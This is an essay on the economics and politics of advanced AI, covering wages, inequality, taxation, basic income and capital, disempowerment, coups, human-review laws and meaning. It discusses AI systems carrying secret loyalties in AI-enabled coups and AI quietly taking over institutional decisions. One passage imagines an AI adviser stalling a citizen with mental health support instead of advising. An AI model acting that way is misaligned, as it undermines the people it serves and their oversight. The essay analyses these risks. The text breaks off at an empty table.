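Restrepo argues that average wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If the AI economy were paying them less than that, their move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already put everyone where they produce the most.

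In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find this much less certain. The proof compares full automation with no automation, and it is unclear whether workers would also gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

Restrepo's own account of the transition includes such losses. If compute is the limiting factor, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise along the way. If software is the limiting factor, a surgeon might earn a large premium because no program can perform surgery. Once one can, her pay would drop immediately to the cost of the compute that replaces her, and total wages can fall too.

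Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace everyone. Sports fans want to watch human struggle, so it's hard to say how much compute would equal an athlete. They concede that this hardly affects the growth forecast, which only requires machines to do enough of the other work. Materials that no amount of labor or compute can produce, such as rare earth minerals, are a more serious problem for the model because they could limit growth.

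Thompson and colleagues also expect automation to be slow. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, and better algorithms have made up for some of the slowdown. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that, even if automation costs halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that computer vision could already do. In Restrepo's model, expensive compute helps the workers it would replace by raising the ceiling on their pay.

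### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Economists often answer fears about wages with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. By this principle, a hairdresser could gain from trading with a machine that does everything better than she does.

| Output in one hour | Legal drafts | or haircuts |
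|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Ana | 1 | 1 |

In the time the machine takes to give a haircut, it could write 10 drafts. In the time Ana takes, she could write one. If she sells haircuts for 5 drafts each, she gets 5 drafts for an hour's work instead of the one she could write herself, and the machine's owner gets a haircut for 5 drafts instead of 10. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in the simplest models, wages rise for this reason after machines can do everything people can. It compares this to how Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

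The principle guarantees that Ana earns more than one draft an hour, but that may not be enough to buy food. At the highest price the owner would accept, 10 drafts per haircut, she earns 80 drafts in an eight-hour day. She can live well on that if a day's food costs 20 drafts, but she can't live on it if food costs 100. Even then, she is better off trading than writing 8 drafts a day herself.

Food could become that expensive if machines need the same land and energy. Suppose the land that feeds and houses the bookkeeper would bring in $5,000 a year as a solar farm for a data center. Its owner will charge her at least $5,000, but she earns at most $4,000. Restrepo accepts that his argument about the zone without AI fails in this case, because the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land.

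*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that even if most people stay employed, their pay and bargaining power may decline while the owners of AI take the gains.

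Employing a person could also cost more than it is worth. Patel suggested in his interview with Imas and Trammell that companies will organize production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell added that a worker responsible for a tenth of a product might lower the quality or speed of the whole. If a worker saves $2 of compute an hour but coordinating with her costs $3, employing her would lose $1 an hour even if she worked for free.

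There are several replies to the fear that wages will fall below subsistence. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns her fields, but her tenant could still go hungry. Trammell and Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income today. They see few signs that this share is rising, so a severe shortage may be far off. But they expect the share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet.

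*On comparative advantage and AGI* proposes that governments make up the difference, as rich countries already do for pensioners. An economy full of machines would produce plenty to pay for this, but most of the income would go to the machines' owners.

### Who owns the machines

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without extra hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports the view that machines have not been easy substitutes for labor, at least in the United States. Once robots can run other robots, an additional robot stays useful without an additional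 worker, and nothing shifts income back toward wages.

The result then depends on who owns capital at the start. A common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before taxes and transfers | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares | probably well over 0.9 |

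About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans have roughly half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to building or running robots. This half owns 1 percent of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent. Startups, which may gain the most from AI, have even fewer owners. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, and Trammell and Patel think full automation could lead to an income Gini of about 0.95.

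They expect the gap to keep widening because the rich save more and have access to better investments. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half. After 30 years, the first family is eight times as rich as the second. Today a talented child of the second family might catch up by earning a high salary or founding a company, but with full automation, machines would do that work.

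Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labor with imported equipment. Their residents may also own little of the capital in their own country. Growiec and colleagues observe that for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves, since residents don't receive them in either case.

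Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labor share reaches zero only in extreme cases. One is that machines replace workers perfectly, which he says would make labor worthless. But wages stay positive in Restrepo's equation, where machines are also perfect replacements, because a worker who costs 1 percent more than a robot can keep her job by accepting 1 percent less.

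In Albrecht's other case, capital grows forever. Investors will keep adding machines only while the annual return covers their impatience, perhaps 3 percent, plus the value machines lose as better ones appear, perhaps 30 percent. If the return falls below 33 percent, accumulation stops, and labor might keep 20 or 30 percent of income. Restrepo avoids this problem by assuming that compute grows without limit, and Thompson and colleagues criticize him for it.

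Wages could still be good if labor's share of income were only 20 percent. If total income grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the labor share fell from 60 to 20 percent, total wages would rise from 60 to 200. Extreme inequality and poverty are therefore separate dangers. Whatever the labor share, a person without capital risks poverty if their wages don't cover food and housing.

Owning capital at the start may not be enough to keep a share of it. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to end up with nearly all capital, because fast technical change creates new kinds of capital that no index fund includes, and AI systems would recognize the valuable kinds before people did. A family that owned part of every company in 2026 could therefore own nothing that matters in 2060.

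### Which taxes would still bring in money

Rich countries finance their governments mainly by taxing wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the maximum revenue from these taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. They recommend different taxes for each of two stages.

While people still do most of the consuming, the main tax should fall on consumption. A constant consumption tax applies to an owner's existing fortune whenever she spends it, and it doesn't discourage saving, because money spent later is taxed at the same rate. It can also redistribute a great deal. If 99 people spend $4,000 each and one spends $1 million, a 25 percent tax raises $349,000. Divided equally, that gives each person $3,490, and each of the 99 has paid $1,000 in tax, for a net gain of $2,490. Korinek and Lockwood would tax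 AI services in the same way, but only when people buy them for their own use, since a tax on companies' use of AI would discourage production.

A consumption tax raises little money if the owners of capital hardly consume. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most value and use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, so the government has to tax their capital directly. It can take more now or leave more capital to grow, much as a forester decides whether to cut trees now or later. In a simple version of the problem, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent a year. If machines own capital worth 1,000 that grows 20 percent a year before tax, a 4 percent tax would give people 40 in the first year and about 46 in the second, while the capital kept growing by 16 percent a year.

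At both stages, taxing economic rent does the least economic harm, because rent is the part of a return that the owner didn't need as an incentive. If an investor would have built a data center for an 8 percent return but earns 20 percent, the government could take most of the extra 12 points and the investor would still have built it. In practice, such rents are hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. Land is easier to tax because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad. A land tax can't raise more than the land earns, which isn't much now. But if machine owners bid up land until workers can't afford food, land will earn far more, so the tax would raise the most money when workers were in greatest need.

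Trammell and Patel favor a steep, progressive tax on capital itself, especially on large inheritances, because only that would also keep ownership from concentrating. They accept that it would slow growth and worry that capital would leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital in about a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, or in a year if it earns 100 percent. They conclude that the tax needs worldwide cooperation, even though a country that refused might soon outgrow all the others combined.

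Albrecht argues that cooperation wouldn't be enough, since people can also avoid the tax by saving less. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes half the return, an investment has to earn 8 percent before tax. Projects that would earn 6 percent never get built, and the workers who would have used them earn less. This argument is good for the decades in which workers and machines still need each other, but weaker at the end point of Restrepo's basic model, where wages no longer depend on how much compute exists. Albrecht also considers only wages, but a worker who loses $500 in pay and receives $3,000 from the tax is better off.

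### Cash, shares and public funds

Money raised by taxing machines has to be distributed before people can live on it. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount in cash. Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money and people with higher incomes pay. Universal basic capital gives everyone shares or other property that earns an income. A sovereign wealth fund owns investments on behalf of the whole country.

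| | Who pays | Who receives | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Owners of capital, and workers if companies build less | Whoever the government chooses | Owners invest abroad or save less |
| Cash transfers | Taxpayers, every year | All residents, or those with low incomes | A government cuts the payments, or its tax revenue shrinks |
| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers or existing shareholders, when people get their shares | Every person, as an owner | The shares lose their value, or people sell them |
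| Sovereign wealth fund | Taxpayers or companies, while the fund builds up | Citizens, through dividends or public services | The fund invests badly, or a government diverts the money |

Cash would help people fastest. Imas pointed out in the interview with Patel that a negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum income from the day it becomes law, while universal basic capital won't help someone who loses a job in six months. The money could still run short early on. Patel described a period in which automation puts many people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely, because machines that can replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow fast. His exception was AI that costs only slightly less than the programmers and other workers it replaces.

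Cash payments also have to keep up with the economy. A basic income of $10,000 is a fifth of an average income of $50,000, but only a fiftieth if the average rises to $500,000. The recipients could still afford food, unless land and energy had become more expensive. Growiec and colleagues therefore want a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with the income from capital. They expect only this or universal basic capital to reduce inequality permanently, because they think nearly all income will eventually come from compute, robots and other capital.

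Universal basic capital gives people a share of that income directly, but someone has to choose which companies' stock to give out. Patel asked what would happen if the government gave everyone stock in Anthropic, but an unknown robotics company then took over the industry. A broad fund lowers this risk, but it can't include startups that don't sell shares to the public. Trammell suggested that a government could use a consumption tax to buy shares at the market price and give them to everyone, so it wouldn't have to seize part of any one company.

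A sovereign wealth fund could buy its shares in the same way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for AI companies to pay a tax in shares, which would make the public a part owner. Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting such funds, along with universal basic capital, before AI displaces much labor. Everyone would then share in the gains if AI turned out to be enormously profitable, without the government having to predict how profitable. Korinek and Lockwood also mention windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share exceptional profits, but these are voluntary. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists earlier overhauls of public finance, such as the creation of the welfare state, and observes that some came late.

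Cash transfers funded by capital taxes leave people most dependent on continued political support, because any legislature can lower the payment or the tax. Imas worries that people who can't earn a wage would be at the mercy of whoever is in power. A sovereign wealth fund is somewhat more secure because the investments already exist, but the government still decides each year how much to pay out and to whom.

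Universal basic capital depends least on such decisions. Once people own shares, they receive dividends without anyone voting, and a government that wants to stop the payments has to take away their property. But children born later need shares too, and so does anyone who has sold theirs. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people may spend their capital might be necessary to keep the poorest from using it up, and somebody would have to enforce that limit for generations. Shares also protect people only while courts uphold the property rights of owners whose work nobody needs.

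## Political power when the state no longer needs workers

Until now, governments have had practical reasons to protect ordinary people and their property, because those people paid taxes, fought wars and kept factories and offices running. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud attributes democracy more to competition between states than to moral progress. In his account, states that schooled ordinary people and gave them a say in government developed stronger armies and economies than their rivals. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. If machines take over production and fighting, people lose the protection that came from being needed.

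### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, work this idea out as a chain of incentives. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power, by voting or rebelling. AI weakens both reasons in steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI. Most start by hiring fewer juniors, which saves money without layoffs, and the cuts then move up to managers.
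2. Talented people without capital can no longer rise through their work, because anyone with money can buy better work from machines.
3. States and companies earn their income from AI and the chips, energy and capital behind it.
4. Spending on people's schooling, health and wages no longer pays for itself, so states and companies cut it.
5. People without money or indispensable work find it harder to demand anything, and they lose what influence they had.

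Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $40,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $12,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. If competition from machines cuts the gain in earnings to $4,000, the government gets back $1,200 and loses $8,800. It might still pay for the schooling, but only because it wanted educated citizens or because voters insisted.

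How far the argument applies depends on why states began to treat people better. Drago and Laine name three causes: the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth and technology, and the incentives just described. AI would add to the wealth and affect the ideas in complicated ways, but only the incentives would clearly become worse for people.

Rich countries spend heavily on people who will never repay the cost, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so incentives can't fully explain why states provide for their citizens. But pensioners vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen how a state treats its citizens when hardly any of them work.

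Drago and Laine doubt that governments would make up for lost wages through redistribution. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that traces past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, the collapse of states and pandemics. They also point out that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners, so a person's standard of living could depend even more on their country of birth. They don't consider any of this inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, to put it in the hands of individual users, and to use technology to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change.

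### The comparison with oil states

A government funded by oil already depends little on its people's work for income. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and many of them think resource wealth tends to make countries poorer and worse governed, a pattern known as the resource curse.

Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo as one example. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak evidence for their argument, because untapped minerals earn a government nothing and long wars have kept the country poor.

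Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, make a more informative comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, a single autocrat then ruled each for decades, and both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
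|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Resource income alone therefore doesn't determine how a state treats its people. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil money to keep it for a small circle unless they fear losing power. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win the population over with clinics and schools. On this explanation, Omanis got public services because they could threaten his rule, and a ruler with an army of machines would have less reason to fear the population.

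Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals had this effect. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect does appear from about 1980. By then, many governments had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, the political effect of AI would depend partly on whether its profits went straight to the government or to many separate owners whom the government had to tax.

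Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so voters and courts had a say in how the state used the money. This supports the case for setting up public funds before AI displaces much labor. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway can't show whether a democracy lasts when the state needs none of these from its people. Even in Drago and Laine's best case, a richer and more unequal Norway where everyone lives well, people without capital can't influence anything beyond their own social circle.

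The comparison with oil also seems to understate AI's effect on political power. An oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, while AI could replace the officials too. Oil wells eventually run dry, but AI keeps improving.

### How losses in one area spread to others

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and four colleagues, extends the argument beyond governments' incentives. It argues that people could be disempowered, losing influence over the institutions that decide their lives, even if no machine set out to seize power. This could happen because three systems that now depend on people would stop depending on them.

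The economy depends on people as workers, and they influence what companies produce by spending their wages. Culture depends on people to write, teach and pass on ideas, and on their staying alive and reasonably productive, because a creed that ruined its followers used to die out with them. If machines did the work and spread the ideas, a harmful creed could survive even after ruining its followers. The state depends on people's taxes and cooperation, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent anyone else.

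In a hypothetical port town, machines have replaced the dockworkers. The town's revenue now comes mostly from the company that runs the port, so the council listens more to the company. The former dockworkers have no work to stop, so they can't strike. They could still protest together, but they get their news from AI systems that the company pays for, and these describe the change as progress. The council then automates its complaints office. People might have resisted any one of these changes using the means of resistance they lost through the others.

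According to the paper, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the port company's system already does that. The loss could also become deadly, because people need land, energy and food, and institutions that no longer answered to them might gradually put those resources to other uses. Kulveit and his coauthors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

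*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. But people might stop or slow the technology before they lose most of their influence, especially if the early losses are painful and easy to see.

### Whether aligned AI would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises the most detailed objections. The first is that if wages vanish, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Owners could have superintelligent systems invest for them, and governments could tax whatever machines earned for themselves. According to the notes, this points to extreme inequality but not to all of humanity losing control.

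Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and would depend on it more once people had nothing else to live on. A pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she can't earn more. He also doubts that people with a legal claim to income always control it. For example, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, collects money in the king's name and descends from customs officials of about the 13th century. Kings once decided what those officials collected and spent the proceeds, but today the king has practically no say.

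One critic answered that kings were forced into this position. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. If monarchs lost control of their revenue this way, the precedent is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss.

The two sides also disagree about culture. The notes argue that people with money would decide which films and ideas succeed, whoever made them, and that others would copy people who were visibly flourishing. Kulveit thinks this gets the order wrong, since culture shapes what people want to buy. He points to anonymous social media users who have almost no money but still influence American politics and some of the world's richest people. The persuasion experiments described earlier support him in part, though the effect of any one conversation mostly faded.

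Their hardest disagreement is about leaders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the few dozen people at the top of the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI advisers were loyal and truthful. The advisers would warn them, and such a small group could probably agree on a remedy. Each ordinary citizen could also have an AI to advise them and represent their political interests.

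Kulveit argues that an institution's AI would serve the institution rather than its leader. He thinks presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time doing what the state or the company requires. If a government's AI were loyal to the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship. If it were loyal to the state, the president might end up approving whatever it proposed, keeping formal authority while the AI made the decisions.

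An AI adviser would also need permission to help. In a later exchange, Kulveit imagined someone whose AI agrees that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform, but then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government and offers mental health support. A citizen's AI would be most useful if the citizen owned it and could act on its advice, just as a good lawyer is more useful in a country with independent courts.

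One defender of the paper imagined two rival teams of people and AI. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while the people in team B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. If that condition puts team B at any disadvantage, team A wins, and team A's people are no longer in control.

A critic replied that team B's AI could compete just as team A's does and defer to people only about how to use what it gains. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes about 1 percent of world output today. Whether team B can keep up depends on whether human control sets it back once or continually. If team B loses 10 percent at the start and then grows as fast as team A, it stays at 90 percent of team A's size. If it falls 1 percent further behind every week, it has 59 percent of team A's size after a year and 7 percent after five years.

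*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends waiting. It argues that work on sudden dangers is more urgent because people would have time to study a gradual problem and powerful AI to help them. This is reasonable as long as people who notice the problem can still do something about it, but the port town's residents would understand their situation best after they had lost the means to change it.

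Much of this dispute makes little difference to most people. According to the notes, there is a real risk that power ends up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, and the paper's mechanisms are much more convincing as an account of how that could happen. The dispute is mostly about whether those few would lose power too, and a resident of the port town who wants a library has little influence either way.

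### Assumptions behind the economic forecasts

In a February 2026 essay, Kulveit argues that in most of their work on life after AGI, economists assume without saying so that the basic structure of society will stay the same. He thinks their mathematics is usually right, but that their conclusions depend on assumptions they seldom mention because those assumptions have always been true.

| Usual assumption | How advanced AI could break it |
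|---|---|
| People do the consuming | AI systems with goals of their own spend resources on them |
| People's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests | Much more capable systems can change what people want |
| The state enforces property rights | Those with power over the state may stop enforcing them |
| Trade and management have familiar costs, which limit the size of firms | AI changes both costs, so firms might grow enormously or dissolve |
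| Competitors are separate, and one can count them | AI systems can copy, split and merge |
| Capital is a thing, and labor is a person | AI multiplies like capital but learns and decides like a worker |

Kulveit illustrates the point about preferences with a five-year-old and her parents. The child has wants, but her parents can usually change them, often just by telling her something she didn't know. The law therefore protects children from adults in ways it doesn't protect adults from one another. He thinks that if people were in the same position with machines, their minds might need similar protection, and theories that assume independent adults who know what they want would no longer apply. A commenter partly agreed but noted that liberal societies already restrict some ways of exploiting people's wants, such as those that cause addiction, and otherwise remain liberal.

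Property rights matter most for the proposals to tax capital or give everyone shares. A person's ownership is often an entry in a database that a state or company maintains, and Kulveit observes that many regimes have ignored such entries when it suited them. A forecast that assumes secure property therefore also assumes that whoever governs will respect it. Trammell and Patel's wealth tax and Korinek and Lockwood's tax on machines both need a government strong enough to collect the money and willing to pass it on.

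He also objects to a familiar use of comparative advantage, which says the hairdresser Ana can trade with a machine because any hour it spends cutting hair is unavailable for legal drafts. If the machine's owner can start another copy, a haircut costs him only the price of running that copy, and he won't pay Ana more than that. Restrepo derived the same ceiling on wages.

Kulveit illustrates how doubts accumulate with a hypothetical analysis that rests on ten crucial assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that they are independent and that the result depends on every one of them, which is seldom true.

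A critic made a similar point in reply and asked for an example of a model whose conclusion fails because AI systems consume or because they influence people's preferences. He argued that forecasts of very fast growth or a falling labor share would still hold in both cases. Kulveit named Trammell and Patel's essay and Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a hundred for the essay and one in a thousand for the paper, but did not show in that reply which of their conclusions would change. The critic seems right about growth and the labor share. Kulveit's objection is stronger against predictions of how well people will live, because those depend on who consumes the output and who enforces the claims to it.

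Other readers corrected details. One expected trade to become more expensive because cheap AI agents make fraud easier. Another thought Kulveit had left out market power, since a few companies might control the best chips and models. Kulveit makes an exception for Anton Korinek, whose work with Lockwood allows for machines that consume.

### Seizing power without many helpers

A small group could also use AI to take power quickly, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to overthrow a government have needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or warn others, but AI could do their work instead.

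Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use in the army or the government. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan the coup and develop weapons.

The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 13 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five people and many machines has a 90 percent chance. Even a plot that stays secret can fail if soldiers' consciences keep them from firing on a crowd.

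Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier. An army of machines would be under more centralized control, which helps whoever is at the top. But programmers can write limits on its use into the code, and such limits may be harder to ignore than the customs that now restrain officers. These limits would not protect anyone from an official who could change the code alone. If several independent bodies had to approve any change, a plotter would again have to win over many people.

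*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that coups are more worrying than a gradual loss of human power, because they would leave power with fewer people and the victims might notice too late to respond. A gradual loss could also make a coup easier. If a government had already replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI to save money, there would be fewer people who could block a coup by refusing to take part.

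### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Legislatures can keep people in some roles by requiring a human decision. How much this protects them depends on what they have to do. If a quick signature is enough, the machine in effect makes the decision, and the person who signs takes the blame for it.

One of the clearest recent examples is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It forbids employers to discipline or fire anyone based solely on an automated system. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), from July 1, 2027 an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must also have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other material such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the result,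 or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that the decision was based mainly on a system and that a person corroborated it.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example, though it says the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. A system reads time cards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. The reviewer checks her file and sees that she was on protected leave, so the company can't use the report against her. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the system works, only whether its claim about the employee is true.

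A reviewer's signature alone would therefore break the law. Accounts differ on what more the law requires. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, but National Law Review says they may also use the data that the system used. If those data are wrong, even a conscientious reviewer could confirm a mistaken decision. The duty to corroborate applies only when an employer relies primarily on the system, so an employer might claim that it did not. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) lists the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the enforcers. They would have to find out what the reviewer did.

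Two other California measures protect professional judgment. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes AB 1979, under which AI may advise in hospitals and clinics but may not replace the judgment of a licensed professional. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports a rule that lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Both leave a wide middle ground between advice and replacement. A doctor who agrees with the AI in every case may be exercising judgment each time or may have stopped thinking, and her signature doesn't show which.

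Illinois went further for therapy in 2025, barring AI from conducting it or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use AI for paperwork and other support, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The ban reserves a whole activity for people, while the review requirement is easier to meet in name only, since a hurried therapist can approve a plan she has barely read.

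The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more understanding than any of these. Under Article 14, developers must design systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of the temptation to trust it automatically. Signing off on the output without understanding it would defeat the article's purpose. But the Act requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and nobody could fully understand a superintelligent system. Courts would then have to forbid its use in high-risk cases or accept a much weaker kind of understanding.

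Some laws limit the legal status of machines. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, so an AI system there can't own property or sue in its own name. This blocks one way for machines to accumulate wealth, but it doesn't require humans to make any decisions. A person can still own a company on paper and let AI run all of it, signing documents without understanding them.

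| Law | What a person must do | Whether signing without understanding is enough |
|---|---|---|
| California, firing and discipline | Corroborate the system's result from records or other evidence | No, but the person need not understand the system |
| California, hospitals and clinics | Exercise professional judgment | No, though violations are hard to detect |
| Illinois, therapy | Conduct the therapy, and review and approve AI-drafted plans | No for therapy; hard to rule out for plans |
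| EU, high-risk systems | Oversee the system, with the ability to override or stop it | No, but the required understanding has limits |
| Utah, legal personhood | Nothing | Yes, for a company that AI runs |

These laws protect people from certain decisions by machines but don't keep many people employed. A California company may still replace its whole accounting department with AI. If that causes a mass layoff, another new law, SB 951, requires the company to state in its layoff notice which jobs it is automating and with what kind of technology.

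The history of SB 947 also shows how much such laws depend on political bargaining. Newsom had vetoed a broader version the year before, complaining that it placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The version he signed no longer covers hiring, promotion or gig workers. Labor unions campaigned for it, and they have influence partly because their members can stop work. Legislators would have less reason to listen to unions if employers could immediately replace every striker.

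## Purpose when machines can do everything better

Even if the political problems are solved and people can live safely and comfortably without working, they might find that nobody needs anything they do. Under the proposed division of labor, they would still choose aims and tell stories. Whether that would be enough for a fulfilling life depends on what they would be missing.

### Pleasure, meaning and purpose

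Pleasure is the easiest of these to supply, since even a hot bath can provide it. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes purpose as a worthwhile goal that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. A woman who has a week to fix her leaking roof before the rains has a purpose, whether or not she enjoys the work.

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. A man who loves restoring church organs meets all these conditions. If he stopped caring about organs, the work would lose its meaning for him. If he copied out *War and Peace* by hand instead, he might love it just as much, but the copies would be worth little. If he could only read about organs, he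 would lack what Wolf calls active engagement. Superintelligence mainly threatens active engagement. He would still love the organs and they would still be worth restoring, but a machine could do the work better.

A drug that made the organ restorer feel fulfilled would not replace his work. In *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*, Hauskeller (2016) explains that fulfillment, in Wolf's sense, is the particular pleasure of engaging with something worth loving. He also questions her view that what we love must lie outside ourselves, because philosophers and musicians seem to love the activity as well as the result. If Hauskeller is right, a machine that restores organs better takes away only part of what the restorer loves.

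### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, build on Wolf's account. They argue that automation can leave people with jobs but with little to be proud of, and they judge an achievement by four things:

1. The value of the result. A neutral result, such as winning a board game, can still count if it displays some excellence.
2. The person's contribution, which must be significant and not a matter of luck. A lottery winner hasn't achieved her fortune.
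3. The cost to the person in effort, time and stress. A higher cost usually makes the achievement greater, but nobody earns extra credit by making a task harder for no reason.
4. Whether the person acted freely. Someone who gives away a fortune at gunpoint deserves less praise.

No single item is decisive. For example, someone who finished a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something. Danaher and Nyholm think automation weakens the first three items. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may walk as far as before, but she no longer works out the route herself.

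People who set goals for machines can take more credit than that worker, but still not much. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, built a machine that found its own strategies, so they can't take credit for its winning moves. By the same reasoning, someone who told a superintelligent system to cure a disease could take little credit for the cure.

Here is how the four criteria apply to four people when machines could do better than each of them:

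| | Value of the result | Own contribution | Cost | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
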